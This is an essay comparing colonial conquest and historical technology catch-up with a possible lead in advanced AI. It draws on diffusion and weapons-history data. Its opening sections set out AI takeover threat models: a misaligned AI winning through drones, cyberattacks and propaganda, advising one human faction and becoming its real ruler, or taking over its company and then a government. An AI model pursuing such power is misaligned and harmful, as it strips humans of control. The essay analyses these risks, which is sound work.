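# Historical technology catch-up and self-improving AI: do capability gaps close or grow?

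## What does the comparison between colonial history and an AI lead claim?

Between about 1500 and the early twentieth century, a handful of European states took control of most of the Americas and Africa and large parts of Asia, usually against peoples who far outnumbered the soldiers they sent. Better ships, weapons and organisation explain part of this, though historians disagree about how much. Nearly all of those territories have since become independent, and some countries that were once far behind have drawn level with the powers that dominated them. South Korea, a Japanese colony until 1945, is one example. Economists call it catch-up when a country that starts behind improves faster than the leader for long enough to close most of the gap.

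Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) turn to this history because they expect advanced AI to create a comparable inequality of power. The inequality might be between the country or company with the best AI and everyone else, or between AI systems and human beings. In either case, the leader is the party with the most advanced technology and the follower is the party behind it. Some writers point to the conquests and conclude that a modest lead can bring domination. Others point to what came afterwards and conclude that domination tends to end, so people could also end domination by AI.

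### Conquest as a precedent

The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A party has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient" for "complete world domination", whether or not it uses them. In Katja Grace's online reading group on the relevant chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), a participant called JoshuaFox offered the Spanish in sixteenth-century America as an example. He said a few hundred men had conquered an empire without resupply from the Old World, and since this had happened twice, he did not think it was a fluke. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from epidemics they unknowingly carried and from local rebels who joined them in large numbers.

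Daniel Kokotajlo turned the example into a full argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), when he was writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, he took the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting held under a promise of peace, and ruled through puppets. Spanish control of the region was complete by 1572. Kokotajlo's third conqueror, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, set out to capture the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean under a plan of 1506. He had largely done so by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers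 and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon.

Kokotajlo drew the lesson that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it is invading and quarrels within its own ranks. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Most important for AI, the invaders' technology need only be somewhat better than their enemies'. Steel armour and gunpowder gave the Spaniards an edge, but their enemies could still kill them. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that they would have lacked the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests and their victims had had no chance to acquire.

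He therefore thinks an AI would not need godlike inventions to take over. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough. The AI might not even have to fight humanity as a whole, because it could advise one human faction in a war against another and end up as the real ruler of the winning side.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian, and critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that Old World diseases mostly explained the conquests. He first added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. Afonso is his best answer to the critics, because neither plague nor civil war contributed to the Portuguese successes. But Afonso took ports, and the great land empires behind them survived. The Portuguese also never conquered China or Japan. The one case without the disease problem therefore shows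 less than the other two. Together, the three conquests support Kokotajlo's claim as a possibility, as he says himself, but don't establish how probable it is.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, adds the Norman conquest of England, the British colonisation of Australia and the division of Africa among European powers. It goes further than earlier writers by concluding that the stronger party sets up an order that the weaker one cannot undo. Africa is an awkward example, because European rule over most of the continent lasted less than a century.

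### Reversal as a precedent

The hopeful argument is that superior technology has never secured permanent domination before, so there is no reason to assume that AI would. Rome fell, the European empires broke up, and companies that once looked unbeatable have lost their markets. Dominated peoples learned to make and use their rulers' weapons, machines and institutions, and foreign rule eventually ended.

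People who draw this inference seldom state that it depends on the leader's speed. A follower catches up only if it moves faster than the leader for long enough. Take a country at half the leader's level whose capability grows by 7% a year. If the leader grows by 2%, the country catches up in 14 to 15 years. If the leader grows by 6%, it takes about 74 years, and if the leader grows by 8%, the country never catches up. Past cases of catch-up therefore reflect the speed of the leaders as well as the ability of the followers, and they carry over to AI only if an AI leader moves at a similar pace relative to those behind it.

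The weaker side must also still be able to act once it has learned enough. In a discussion that followed his essay, Kokotajlo imagined an inhabitant of the Americas in 1492 who hears of strange invaders across the sea and wonders how long there will be to respond. Would it be "a very gradual conquest, that takes many decades", leaving time to study the invaders, adopt their technology and unite against them? "Or will events move too quickly for us to do those things?" He thought events in the Americas had moved too quickly, though he said he knew little of the history. He also argued that the date that matters is when the invaded lose any realistic chance of expelling the invader, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. On that view, a rebellion that succeeds 300 years later is little comfort to anyone alive at the conquest.

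*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives another argument against the hopeful inference. It examines why past regimes fell and whether the same causes would operate in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Some regimes fell to foreign invasion, which a single world government would not face. Others changed because rulers aged and died and their successors had other ideas, but AI systems can be copied and do not age. New technologies also favoured new groups and new values, though a coalition that already dominated and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted could probably withstand the disruption. A regime that had automated its army and administration would also no longer depend on soldiers and officials, whose defections helped bring down past regimes.

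Some of these causes matter less than they seem to. The three cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Their argument covers only what is technically feasible for an institution that is already dominant and whose AI systems reliably do what it wants, and they say nobody yet knows how to make AI systems do this reliably. It does not explain how a party would become dominant, which depends on the relative speeds of leader and follower.

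### Who leads and who follows

People apply the comparison to two kinds of pairs. In one, both parties are human: rival states, rival companies, or a company and the public. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises an argument of this kind by the political scientist Allison Stanger. She likens today's technology firms to the British East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India, and warns of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". The debate about an AI race between the great powers also concerns human parties. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* examines the thesis that AI could give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage over the others.

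In the other pair, the leader is an AI system, or many of them, and the follower is humanity. This case arises only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Misalignment does not require malice. Human interference may get in the way of a system pursuing some harmless-sounding goal, much as local landowners got in the way of a colonial government's plans for a plantation.

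Rival states and humanity as a whole would have to catch up in different ways. A rival state can hire the leader's engineers, buy its products, copy its published ideas or steal its designs. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad. Humans cannot copy an AI system's speed of thought in the same way. They would have to rely on other AI systems that they do control, so the contest would be between controlled and uncontrolled AI. Colonial cases in which the weaker side acquired the stronger side's weapons are therefore most relevant to rival states and least relevant to humanity as a whole.

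A company's lead can also pass to its AI. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) mainly feared that a misaligned AI inside the leading company might inherit the company's lead and try to rule the world, not that the company itself would try. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead of the others to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it, probably after the company's own AI systems had gained control of the company.

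### Three ways to measure a gap

Whether a gap is closing depends on how one measures it. Suppose for simplicity that a single number can express capability, and that the leader is at 100 and the follower at 50. The absolute difference is the leader's capability minus the follower's, which is 50. The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's, which is 2. The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. If the leader was at 50 ten years ago, the lag is ten years.

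The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions. If the leader goes from 100 to 200 while the follower goes from 20 to 80, the difference grows from 80 to 120 but the ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. The ratio is more useful in most arguments about catch-up because it falls whenever the follower grows by a larger percentage than the leader. An unqualified claim that a gap is widening is best read as a claim that the ratio is rising.

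How the time lag behaves depends on the kind of growth. Under exponential growth, capability rises by a constant percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time. If capability starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 8 after thirty. Under accelerating growth, which some writers call superexponential, the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, then two, then one, capability reaches 2 in year 8, 4 in year 12, 8 in year 14 and 16 in year 15. This pattern cannot continue forever, since capability would reach infinity in year 16, but it can describe a period of rapid progress.

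The table shows a leader and a follower under both patterns. The follower stays ten years behind in the exponential case, but cuts its lag from three years to two in the accelerating case.

| Leader's growth | Year | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 years |
| Exponential | 30 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 years |
| Accelerating | 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3 years |
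| Accelerating | 15 | 16 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 2 years |

If capabilities grow exponentially, a follower that stays the same number of years behind the leader also keeps a constant ratio to it. When the growth rate itself rises, the follower can get closer in time while becoming weaker relative to the leader. In this example, the follower's lag falls from three years to two, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's more than doubles, because the leader now makes far more progress in two years than it previously did in three.

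In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that if AI made history move 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and that one project might well gain and keep such a lead. He withdrew much of this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, saying he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. He compares two identical cars that accelerate one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that enters the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally (ideas that everybody can use), the gap in distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

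Kokotajlo concluded that a leading project which produces only a small part of the world's progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead while everything sped up. But he still held that faster progress also shortens the lead a party needs to dominate. A commenter suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, not the lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought there was probably a better model along those lines. If the commenter is right, a follower's shrinking time lag gives only weak reassurance that the leader could not dominate.

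## How long did countries take to adopt the leaders' technology?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention, an interval economists call the adoption lag. The technologies include steamships, railways, cars, the telephone, electricity, personal computers and the internet, but no weapons, which matters in a debate about conquest.

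The average adoption lag of 45 years overstates how far a typical follower trailed the leader, because it is measured from a technology's invention and the leaders were slow to adopt too. In a draft of the same paper that put the average at 47 years, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and that Japan adopted them in 1901. Japan's adoption lag was therefore 113 years, but Japan was 88 years behind the United States. Lags also varied widely. The median was 35 years, and differences between technologies accounted for about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

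### Estimating an arrival date from a curve

Comin and Hobijn estimate when each country adopted a technology from its diffusion curve rather than from records of first use. The curve plots how much of the technology the country uses each year, in units such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of telephones. They adjust for income, since richer countries use more of most things. They assume that improved versions of a technology keep appearing and that each country adopts them with a constant delay. The first few versions raise productivity a lot and later ones add less, so use climbs steeply at first and then settles into a steady trend. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the country started recently.

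In simplified form, the logarithm of a country's use in year *t* contains the term

*b* × ln(*t* − *v* − *D*)

where *v* is the year of invention, *D* is the adoption lag and *b* is a positive constant that is the same for every country. The expression in brackets is the number of years since adoption, and the term rises each year by roughly *b* divided by that number. Take the telephone, invented in 1876, and two countries that adopted it in 1886 and 1926. In 1936 the term is rising at *b*/50 in the first country and *b*/10 in the second, five times as fast. Working backwards from such differences gives the year of adoption. A separate constant for each country moves its whole curve up or down, and so captures how much of the technology the country uses.

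The resulting dates are best fits, which can be decades away from the first recorded arrival. Japan had owned steam warships since the 1850s, long before the estimated date of 1901 for its merchant fleet. The curve also fits Japan's record badly, because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of that fleet. Comin and Hobijn estimate the standard shape of each curve from American data and apply it to the other countries. Of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data, nearly a third gave an adoption date more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those estimates. Some came from African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war, so the average may leave out some of the least successful followers.

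### Why the lag got shorter

Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so neither digital technology nor post-war globalisation can have started it.

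Part of the decline in adoption lags comes from the data ending in 2003. Records that stop then cannot show a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 1983. Countries that adopt it later are missing, so the average lag looks shorter than it will eventually be. This problem is much smaller for nineteenth-century inventions, because most slow adopters had time to appear in the records. It therefore probably exaggerates the decline but doesn't create it.

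Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the exercise to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They added mobile networks, wind power, solar power and electric cars. Solar power and electric cars did not fit the earlier pattern. The average lag is 56 years for solar power, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The estimated lag for electric cars hardly differs between countries, because almost every country waited until the cars were worth buying. A long lag can therefore reflect an immature technology as well as a country that was slow to adopt it.

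Countries that caught up with the leaders first shortened their lags in adopting technology. Even Japan, a celebrated example, took about a century to catch up. It adopted nineteenth-century inventions about as late as other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and twentieth-century inventions sooner than most of them. Its income per head rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 56% in 1920 and 126% in 1980, when it was about equal to Britain's but still a third below that of the United States.

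South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted newer ones about as quickly as the OECD countries did. Latin America adopted the older technologies faster than the average country, but fell behind after the Second World War.

### Having a technology and using it heavily

After a technology reaches a country, its use still has to grow. A country can have a telephone exchange in its capital and almost no telephones anywhere else. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) measured how fast use grew, with data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. Within a typical technology, countries converged at an average rate of 4% a year. At that rate, a gap halves about every 17 years.

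Such studies usually measure the gap proportionally. A country with one-eighth as many telephones per head as the leader, for example, is three doublings behind. After 17 years it would be one and a half doublings behind, with about 35% of the leader's level, and after 34 years it would have about 59%. Countries do converge this way, but slowly, and a country can still be behind after two generations.

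Comin and colleagues also found that convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. The 4% rate is an average over both groups, so the rate for the newer technologies is below 12%. If the older ones converged at 2% a year and the newer ones at 6%, for example, the half-lives would be about 34 and 11 years.

A country can have a technology and still use it far less than the leaders do. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) calculated how many years countries trailed the United States in their use of ten technologies. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its lag was 41 years. In 1970, countries more than 50 years behind the United States had electricity but produced too little to keep one 60-watt bulb per person lit all the time.

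By the same measure, South Korea's income was 183 years behind that of the United States in 1950 and 34 years behind in 2000. Taiwan's lag fell from 172 years to 24, and China's from 316 to 106. Countries with the longest lags tended to cut them most. But conventional studies, which compare growth rates over the same calendar years, had found no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. Both results can be true because American income rose slowly for most of its early history, so a poor country could cut its time lag after 1950 without lowering the ratio of American income to its own.

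In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated the adoption lag and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Intensity of use is how widely a country uses a technology once it has arrived. The average adoption lag was 42 years. Lags shortened faster outside the West, so the gap in arrival times closed. But non-Western countries fell further behind in how intensively they used newer technologies. On average, they used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries, after adjusting for their smaller economies.

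Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives two examples of this pattern. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships runs 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers runs only 11 years behind that of the United States. But the gap in use was wider for computers. Relative to the size of its economy, the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam, while Britain had about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia.

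The trend in Comin and Mestieri implies that a typical country outside the West would use a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of Western intensity and one invented in 1980 at about 25%. This trend is much less regular than the fall in adoption lags, and the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. All their versions of the calculation show a decline, but the estimated rate ranges from 0.37% to 0.89% a year. If they are right, the 4% convergence within each technology doesn't by itself show that followers were catching up overall. Followers gained ground on each technology after it arrived, but new technologies kept arriving, and followers were starting from, or heading for, a wider gap in those.

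Figures from Fink and colleagues show how little the two measures move together. The last column takes the level in advanced economies as 100.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 years | 86 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years | 62 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46 |
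| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135 |

Fink and colleagues read the last row as a sign that digital technology may be closing the gap. For technologies invented before 1990, they too found that poorer countries fell behind in intensity, by about 0.3% a year, but the trend reversed for the three mobile networks since then, 2G, 3G and 4G. The evidence is thin, because it rests on three related technologies and measures how many people a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. For mobile phones themselves, which are a separate technology in the same data, intensity is about 43% of the advanced economies' level. Masts went up quickly, but use by the people living near them lagged behind, as it had with the telephone.

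### Buying weapons and making them

Statistics on a technology's arrival also leave out who controlled it. Headrick's *The Tentacles of Progress* (1988) describes how European empires moved large amounts of equipment and expertise to their colonies in Asia and Africa between 1850 and 1940. The colonies got railways, telegraphs, irrigation works and mines, but they did not industrialise. Headrick distinguishes the geographic transfer of a technology, in which the machines and the people who run them move to a new place, from its cultural diffusion, in which the local population learns to run, build and improve the machines. He argues that colonial governments blocked cultural diffusion by giving only Europeans access to technical education and by discouraging local entrepreneurs.

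A railway in colonial India counts as Indian adoption in a diffusion curve, even if Europeans designed it, managed it and supplied the locomotives. This is a serious flaw in the measure for a follower that hopes to end its subordination, because equipment that belongs to the dominant power may strengthen that power's hold, for example by carrying its troops.

The problem is most acute for weapons, because a state can buy them without being able to replace them. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) examines 29 military technologies useful for repression and finds that they spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. A related dataset, *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* (2023), indicates that arms spread faster than civilian technology. The 45-year average therefore probably overstates how long governments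 took to obtain modern weapons.

Weapons can spread quickly without helping the general population. Hariri and Wingender study rulers who could repress their subjects with imported weapons while the rest of the country was still poor and weakly organised, and they find that this held back democracy. In many countries, the government caught up rather than the country as a whole, and it gained power mainly relative to its own people.

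The table lists six attempts to master a stronger power's weapons. "First contact" means the first encounter with the weapons or the kind of army in question.

| Case | First contact | Effective use | Domestic manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, matchlock guns | 1543, from Portuguese traders | 1575, in large numbers at Nagashino | Within a few years of 1543 |
| Japan, modern rifles and warships | 1853, an American squadron | 1894–95 against China, 1904–05 against Russia | Own rifle design in 1880, first battleship launched in 1906 |
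| Māori, muskets | Early 1800s, by trade | 1820s against other Māori, 1845 against British troops | No guns |
| Egypt, European-style army | 1798, the French invasion | 1832, against the Ottoman Empire | Arsenals from the 1820s, in decline after 1841 |
| Ethiopia, modern rifles and artillery | 1868, a British expedition | 1896, against Italy | None on any scale before the Italian conquest of 1935–36 |
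| China, modern rifles and warships | 1839–42, war with Britain | 1860s–70s against rebels, but not against Japan in 1894–95 | Arsenal in Shanghai from 1865 |

Countries that succeeded took roughly 30 to 45 years after first contact to use the technology effectively against a serious opponent. This is close to the civilian averages partly by coincidence, because the starting dates are a matter of judgement. Ethiopian armies, for instance, had used guns since the sixteenth century, and 1868 marks only their first encounter with an industrial army.

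Countries that could make modern weapons did not always use them well, and some countries fought well with weapons they could not make. China had run a modern arsenal for 30 years when it lost to Japan, which had started later. Ethiopia and the Māori fought well with imported guns, but their catch-up depended on suppliers who could change the terms or stop selling. Ethiopia could at first play European suppliers off against each other, and it even bought rifles from Italy before defeating it. When Italy invaded again in 1935, Britain and France were holding up arms shipments to Ethiopia.

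A country could also lose manufacturing it had built up. Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, built arsenals and a conscript army that beat the Ottomans, his nominal overlords. In 1840–41 the European powers imposed a settlement that cut the army to 18,000 men, which left the arsenals with little purpose. Britain occupied the country in 1882.

Japanese smiths could copy a matchlock within a few years because it was made at a forge and Japan had excellent swordsmiths. Skilled smiths were not enough to copy a steel warship, because by the late nineteenth century industrial production required machine tools, chemical plants, engineers and far more money than an early workshop had. Countries therefore took much longer to go from using a technology to making it. When Japan launched its first home-built battleship, the *Satsuma*, Britain was already completing HMS *Dreadnought*, which made the *Satsuma*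 outdated before it entered service.

### Who is missing from the evidence

People remember Japan and Ethiopia because they are exceptions. Far more peoples tried to adopt European weapons and were conquered anyway, and many others had no time to try. The Aztec capital fell two years after Cortés landed, while the quickest success in the table took 28 years. Six well-known cases can show that military catch-up was possible and roughly how long it took when it worked, but not how often dominated peoples managed it.

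Statistics do not remove this bias, and they add another. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, by Hariri and Wingender, records when the army or police of each state in the international system first adopted a given weapon. Colonized peoples had no state in that system, so they enter the data only after independence, if at all. The dates also mark only first adoption, so they don't show whether a government owned 50 machine guns or 5,000, or whether it could repair them.

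Comin and Mestieri have the opposite problem, because they follow an older classification that includes Japan among 17 "Western" countries. This counts the most successful follower of the past two centuries as a leader, which makes the remaining followers look worse. They checked their results by dividing the non-Western countries into four groups by income in 2000, but this too sorts countries by where they ended up. A fair test would follow every country that was behind in 1850, including those that no longer exist.

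## How fast were the leading powers themselves advancing?

The leading powers advanced slowly in most of what they made before 1800, as the hopeful reading of colonial history assumes. Productivity, the output people get from a given amount of labour, materials and equipment, usually grew by 0.1% a year or less in the large sectors of pre-industrial economies. At 0.1% a year, it takes about 700 years to double. But European gunmakers and armies improved several times faster than the economy around them for four centuries, and their pace probably rose again after about 1840.

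### Gunpowder weapons before 1800

The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, estimated the speed of this progress from the prices of cannon, handguns and gunpowder in England, France and Germany. If a pistol gets cheaper while wages, iron and wood cost the same as before, gunsmiths must have learned to make it with less. Since wages and materials did change in price, he subtracts their effect:

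ln *p* − (*s*₁ ln *w*₁ + *s*₂ ln *w*₂ + …) = *a* − *bt*

Here *p* is the price of the weapon, each *w* is the price of an input such as skilled labour or iron, each *s* is that input's share of the total cost, *a* is a constant and *t* is the year. Hoffman is estimating *b*, the yearly growth of productivity. He seldom had prices for a gun and all its inputs in the same year, so he used long-run averages for the inputs. He also guessed the shares, usually giving half to skilled labour and dividing the rest equally among the other inputs. Other guesses changed *b* by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The method assumes that guns sold for roughly what they cost to make. Hoffman argues they did, because many small workshops competed for the work and governments shopped around.

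By this method, productivity grew by 0.1% a year for French muskets, 0.6% for French cannon and English muskets, 0.8% for English pistols and 1.4% for English cannon. A second method compares guns with everyday metal goods, spades in England and lathing nails in France, and gives higher rates, up to 2.4% for English cannon. Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) puts the median at 0.6% for the first method and 1.1% for the second. Relative to a spade, an English pistol cost about six times as much in the mid-sixteenth century as in the early eighteenth.

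These figures are based on thin records. The 2.4% for English cannon comes from ten prices over 57 years, and a similar figure for English muskets comes from seven. The 0.1% for French muskets could easily be zero. Gunpowder may have become cheaper partly because saltpetre, its main ingredient, did. Hoffman calculates that if the true typical rate were 0.4%, chance would produce estimates as high as his only about 6% of the time. But this calculation assumes his seven estimates are independent, although the four English ones all use the same spade prices and the three French ones all use the same nail prices.

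Hoffman thinks his rates are too low, if anything. They leave out better tactics and most naval progress, and he counts a flintlock as the same product as the clumsier matchlock it replaced. Few prices survive from the first years of a new weapon, when makers learn fastest, so the rates mostly miss that period too. An exception is Frankfurt, which bought some of the earliest handguns between 1399 and 1431. Its records imply growth of 3% a year, as metalworkers found out how little copper they could use without the gun bursting.

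Firing rates come closer to measuring what a weapon did in battle. Around 1600, about 40% of French infantrymen carried guns. A matchlock fired once a minute and misfired half the time, so the average soldier got off 0.2 successful shots a minute. By 1750 every infantryman had a flintlock that fired three times a minute and misfired a third of the time, for two successful shots a minute. This tenfold rise amounts to 1.5% a year, or a doubling every 45 years. The misfire rates are round numbers, so the result is approximate. The English navy's firepower relative to its ships and crews grew by 0.4% a year between 1588 and 1680.

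These rates imply a widening gap only if other powers were improving more slowly, and Hoffman could not calculate comparable rates for Asia. He did find two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630, that were three to nine times as high as English and French ones relative to the price of food, though he warns that one may be for a special weapon. The arms trade is better evidence. Rulers from the Ottoman Empire to China hired European gunfounders and officers, but Europeans did not hire theirs. In seventeenth-century China, Jesuit missionaries helped make cannon for the emperors using knowledge from books. The Chinese craftsmen who cast the guns were probably as skilled as any in Europe, but they learned European methods of designing and testing guns from the books.

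China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had all made guns for generations, and the Japanese discovered how to keep up continuous musket fire about 20 years before the Europeans did. But by the late seventeenth century all three had fallen behind. Hoffman argues that this happened because western European rulers fought each other constantly, taxed heavily to do it, relied on gunpowder, and could buy or copy their rivals' latest improvements. Chinese emperors were at war about as often, but nearly always against nomads, and mounted archers were more effective than gunners against them. Even at 0.6% a year, productivity rises sixfold in three centuries.

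### From the musket to the machine gun

In 1840 most European infantry stood shoulder to shoulder and fired smoothbore muskets, which were of little use beyond about 120 yards. In the 1850s armies adopted rifled muskets, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and make it accurate at several times that distance. Prussia had begun to adopt a breech-loader, a gun loaded from the rear of the barrel, in 1841. Its soldiers could reload lying down, and in 1866 they shot down Austrians who had to stand up to load. In the 1880s armies turned to repeating rifles, which hold several cartridges in a magazine, and to smokeless powder, which did not give away the shooter's position. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1884 used the recoil of each shot to load the next.

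Historians often measure such changes with an index that the American soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy and his colleagues devised for a United States Army study, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). The index combines rate of fire, range and other qualities into one score for each weapon. Hoffman used the scores to calculate how fast each soldier's killing power grew. The table shows his results beside the earlier ones, with a range of values where he was unsure how many men served a gun. The rate for torpedoes is calculated from his statement that their range grew fiftyfold in the half-century before the First World War.

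| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity in making French cannon | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| Successful shots per French infantryman | 1600–1750 | 1.5% | about 45 years |
| Lethality per soldier, flintlock to magazine rifle | 1750–1903 | 1.6% | about 45 years |
| Lethality per soldier, flintlock to machine gun | 1750–1918 | 1.4–2.0% | 35–50 years |
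| Lethality per gunner, field artillery | 1765–1898 | 4.4–5.1% | 14–16 years |
| Range of torpedoes | about 1864–1914 | about 8% | about 9 years |

The average rates for rifles and machine guns understate how fast these weapons improved after 1840, because the averages begin in 1750 and infantry weapons changed little for the next 90 years. Hoffman estimates that the rifle of the early twentieth century was more than ten times as lethal as the flintlock. If nearly all of that gain came after 1840, lethality grew about 3.7% a year, doubling every 19 years. On the same assumption, the rate for a machine gun with a crew of three was between 4% and 5% a year. By these estimates, infantry weapons improved more than twice as fast after 1840 as French musketry had in the two centuries before the French Revolution.

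The comparison is loose because no single good measure covers both periods. Rate of fire comes closest, and its growth slowed from 1.5% a year in the 150 years before 1750 to between 0.3% and 1.1% a year from 1750 to 1911. Hoffman correctly replies that a rifle of 1911 also reached five times as far as a musket and was far more accurate, but the case for faster progress in the nineteenth century then depends on how an index weighs range against rate of fire.

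Dupuy's index is also crude because it scores weapons under ideal conditions, whereas real soldiers spread out and dig in. French 75-millimetre field guns, the weapon behind the 4.4–5.1% in the table, could cut down charging infantry but did little to men in trenches. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy's group made two versions of the index, a theoretical one for comparing weapons with each other and an operational one for comparing them through history. Hoffman's rates use the theoretical version, so they describe what weapons could do to an ideal target and are a poor guide to how many people died in battles. The share of an army lost in a typical battle fell over these centuries because troops dispersed. An army's chance of winning also doesn't rise in proportion to its weapons' scores.

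Leading armies were also slow to adopt new weapons and to learn how to use them. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization found that 15 to 20 years usually passed between a weapon's invention and its adoption, and that armies did not fully adapt their tactics to the new rifles, machine guns and artillery until 1918. In an annex to the study, the historian Theodore Ropp wrote of the "almost glacial slowness" with which deadlier weapons changed war. A follower that bought the latest rifle in 1880 was therefore not as far behind in practice as the scores suggest, because the leaders had yet to learn how to fight with it.

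### From sail to the *Dreadnought*

Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar in 1805, HMS *Victory*, was 40 years old and still one of the most powerful ships afloat. Half a century later, no ship could have remained among the most powerful for so long. France began to adopt explosive shells for its warships in 1827, and in 1853 a Russian squadron used such shells to destroy an Ottoman fleet at Sinope. In the 1840s Britain and France raced to build steam warships, and both soon replaced paddle wheels with screw propellers, which were harder for enemy guns to hit. In 1858 France began building a fleet of iron-clad wooden ships, and Britain answered with HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled ship that was unmatched when it entered service in 1861. Within about ten years, turret ships without masts had made *Warrior* obsolete.

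Guns and armour then improved in response to each other. Steelmakers in France and Germany found ways to harden the face of a steel plate without making it brittle, and by 1893 Krupp's steel stopped as much as 1860s wrought iron more than twice as thick. That is a gain of a little over 2% a year. Torpedoes improved much faster and allowed small boats to sink battleships, so navies built destroyers to stop those boats. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns of a single calibre and steam turbines instead of the usual piston engines. It outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own, but ships with heavier guns outclassed it within about five years.

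Warships were improving so quickly that China's fleet, which was up to date when delivered, fell behind after China bought almost no new ships for six years. In the 1880s, China took delivery of two German-built battleships that were stronger than anything in the Japanese navy. It bought almost nothing new after 1888, while Japan bought faster cruisers with quick-firing guns. Japan defeated the Chinese fleet off the Yalu River in 1894, though poor ammunition and training also contributed to China's loss.

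### A wider gap between armies

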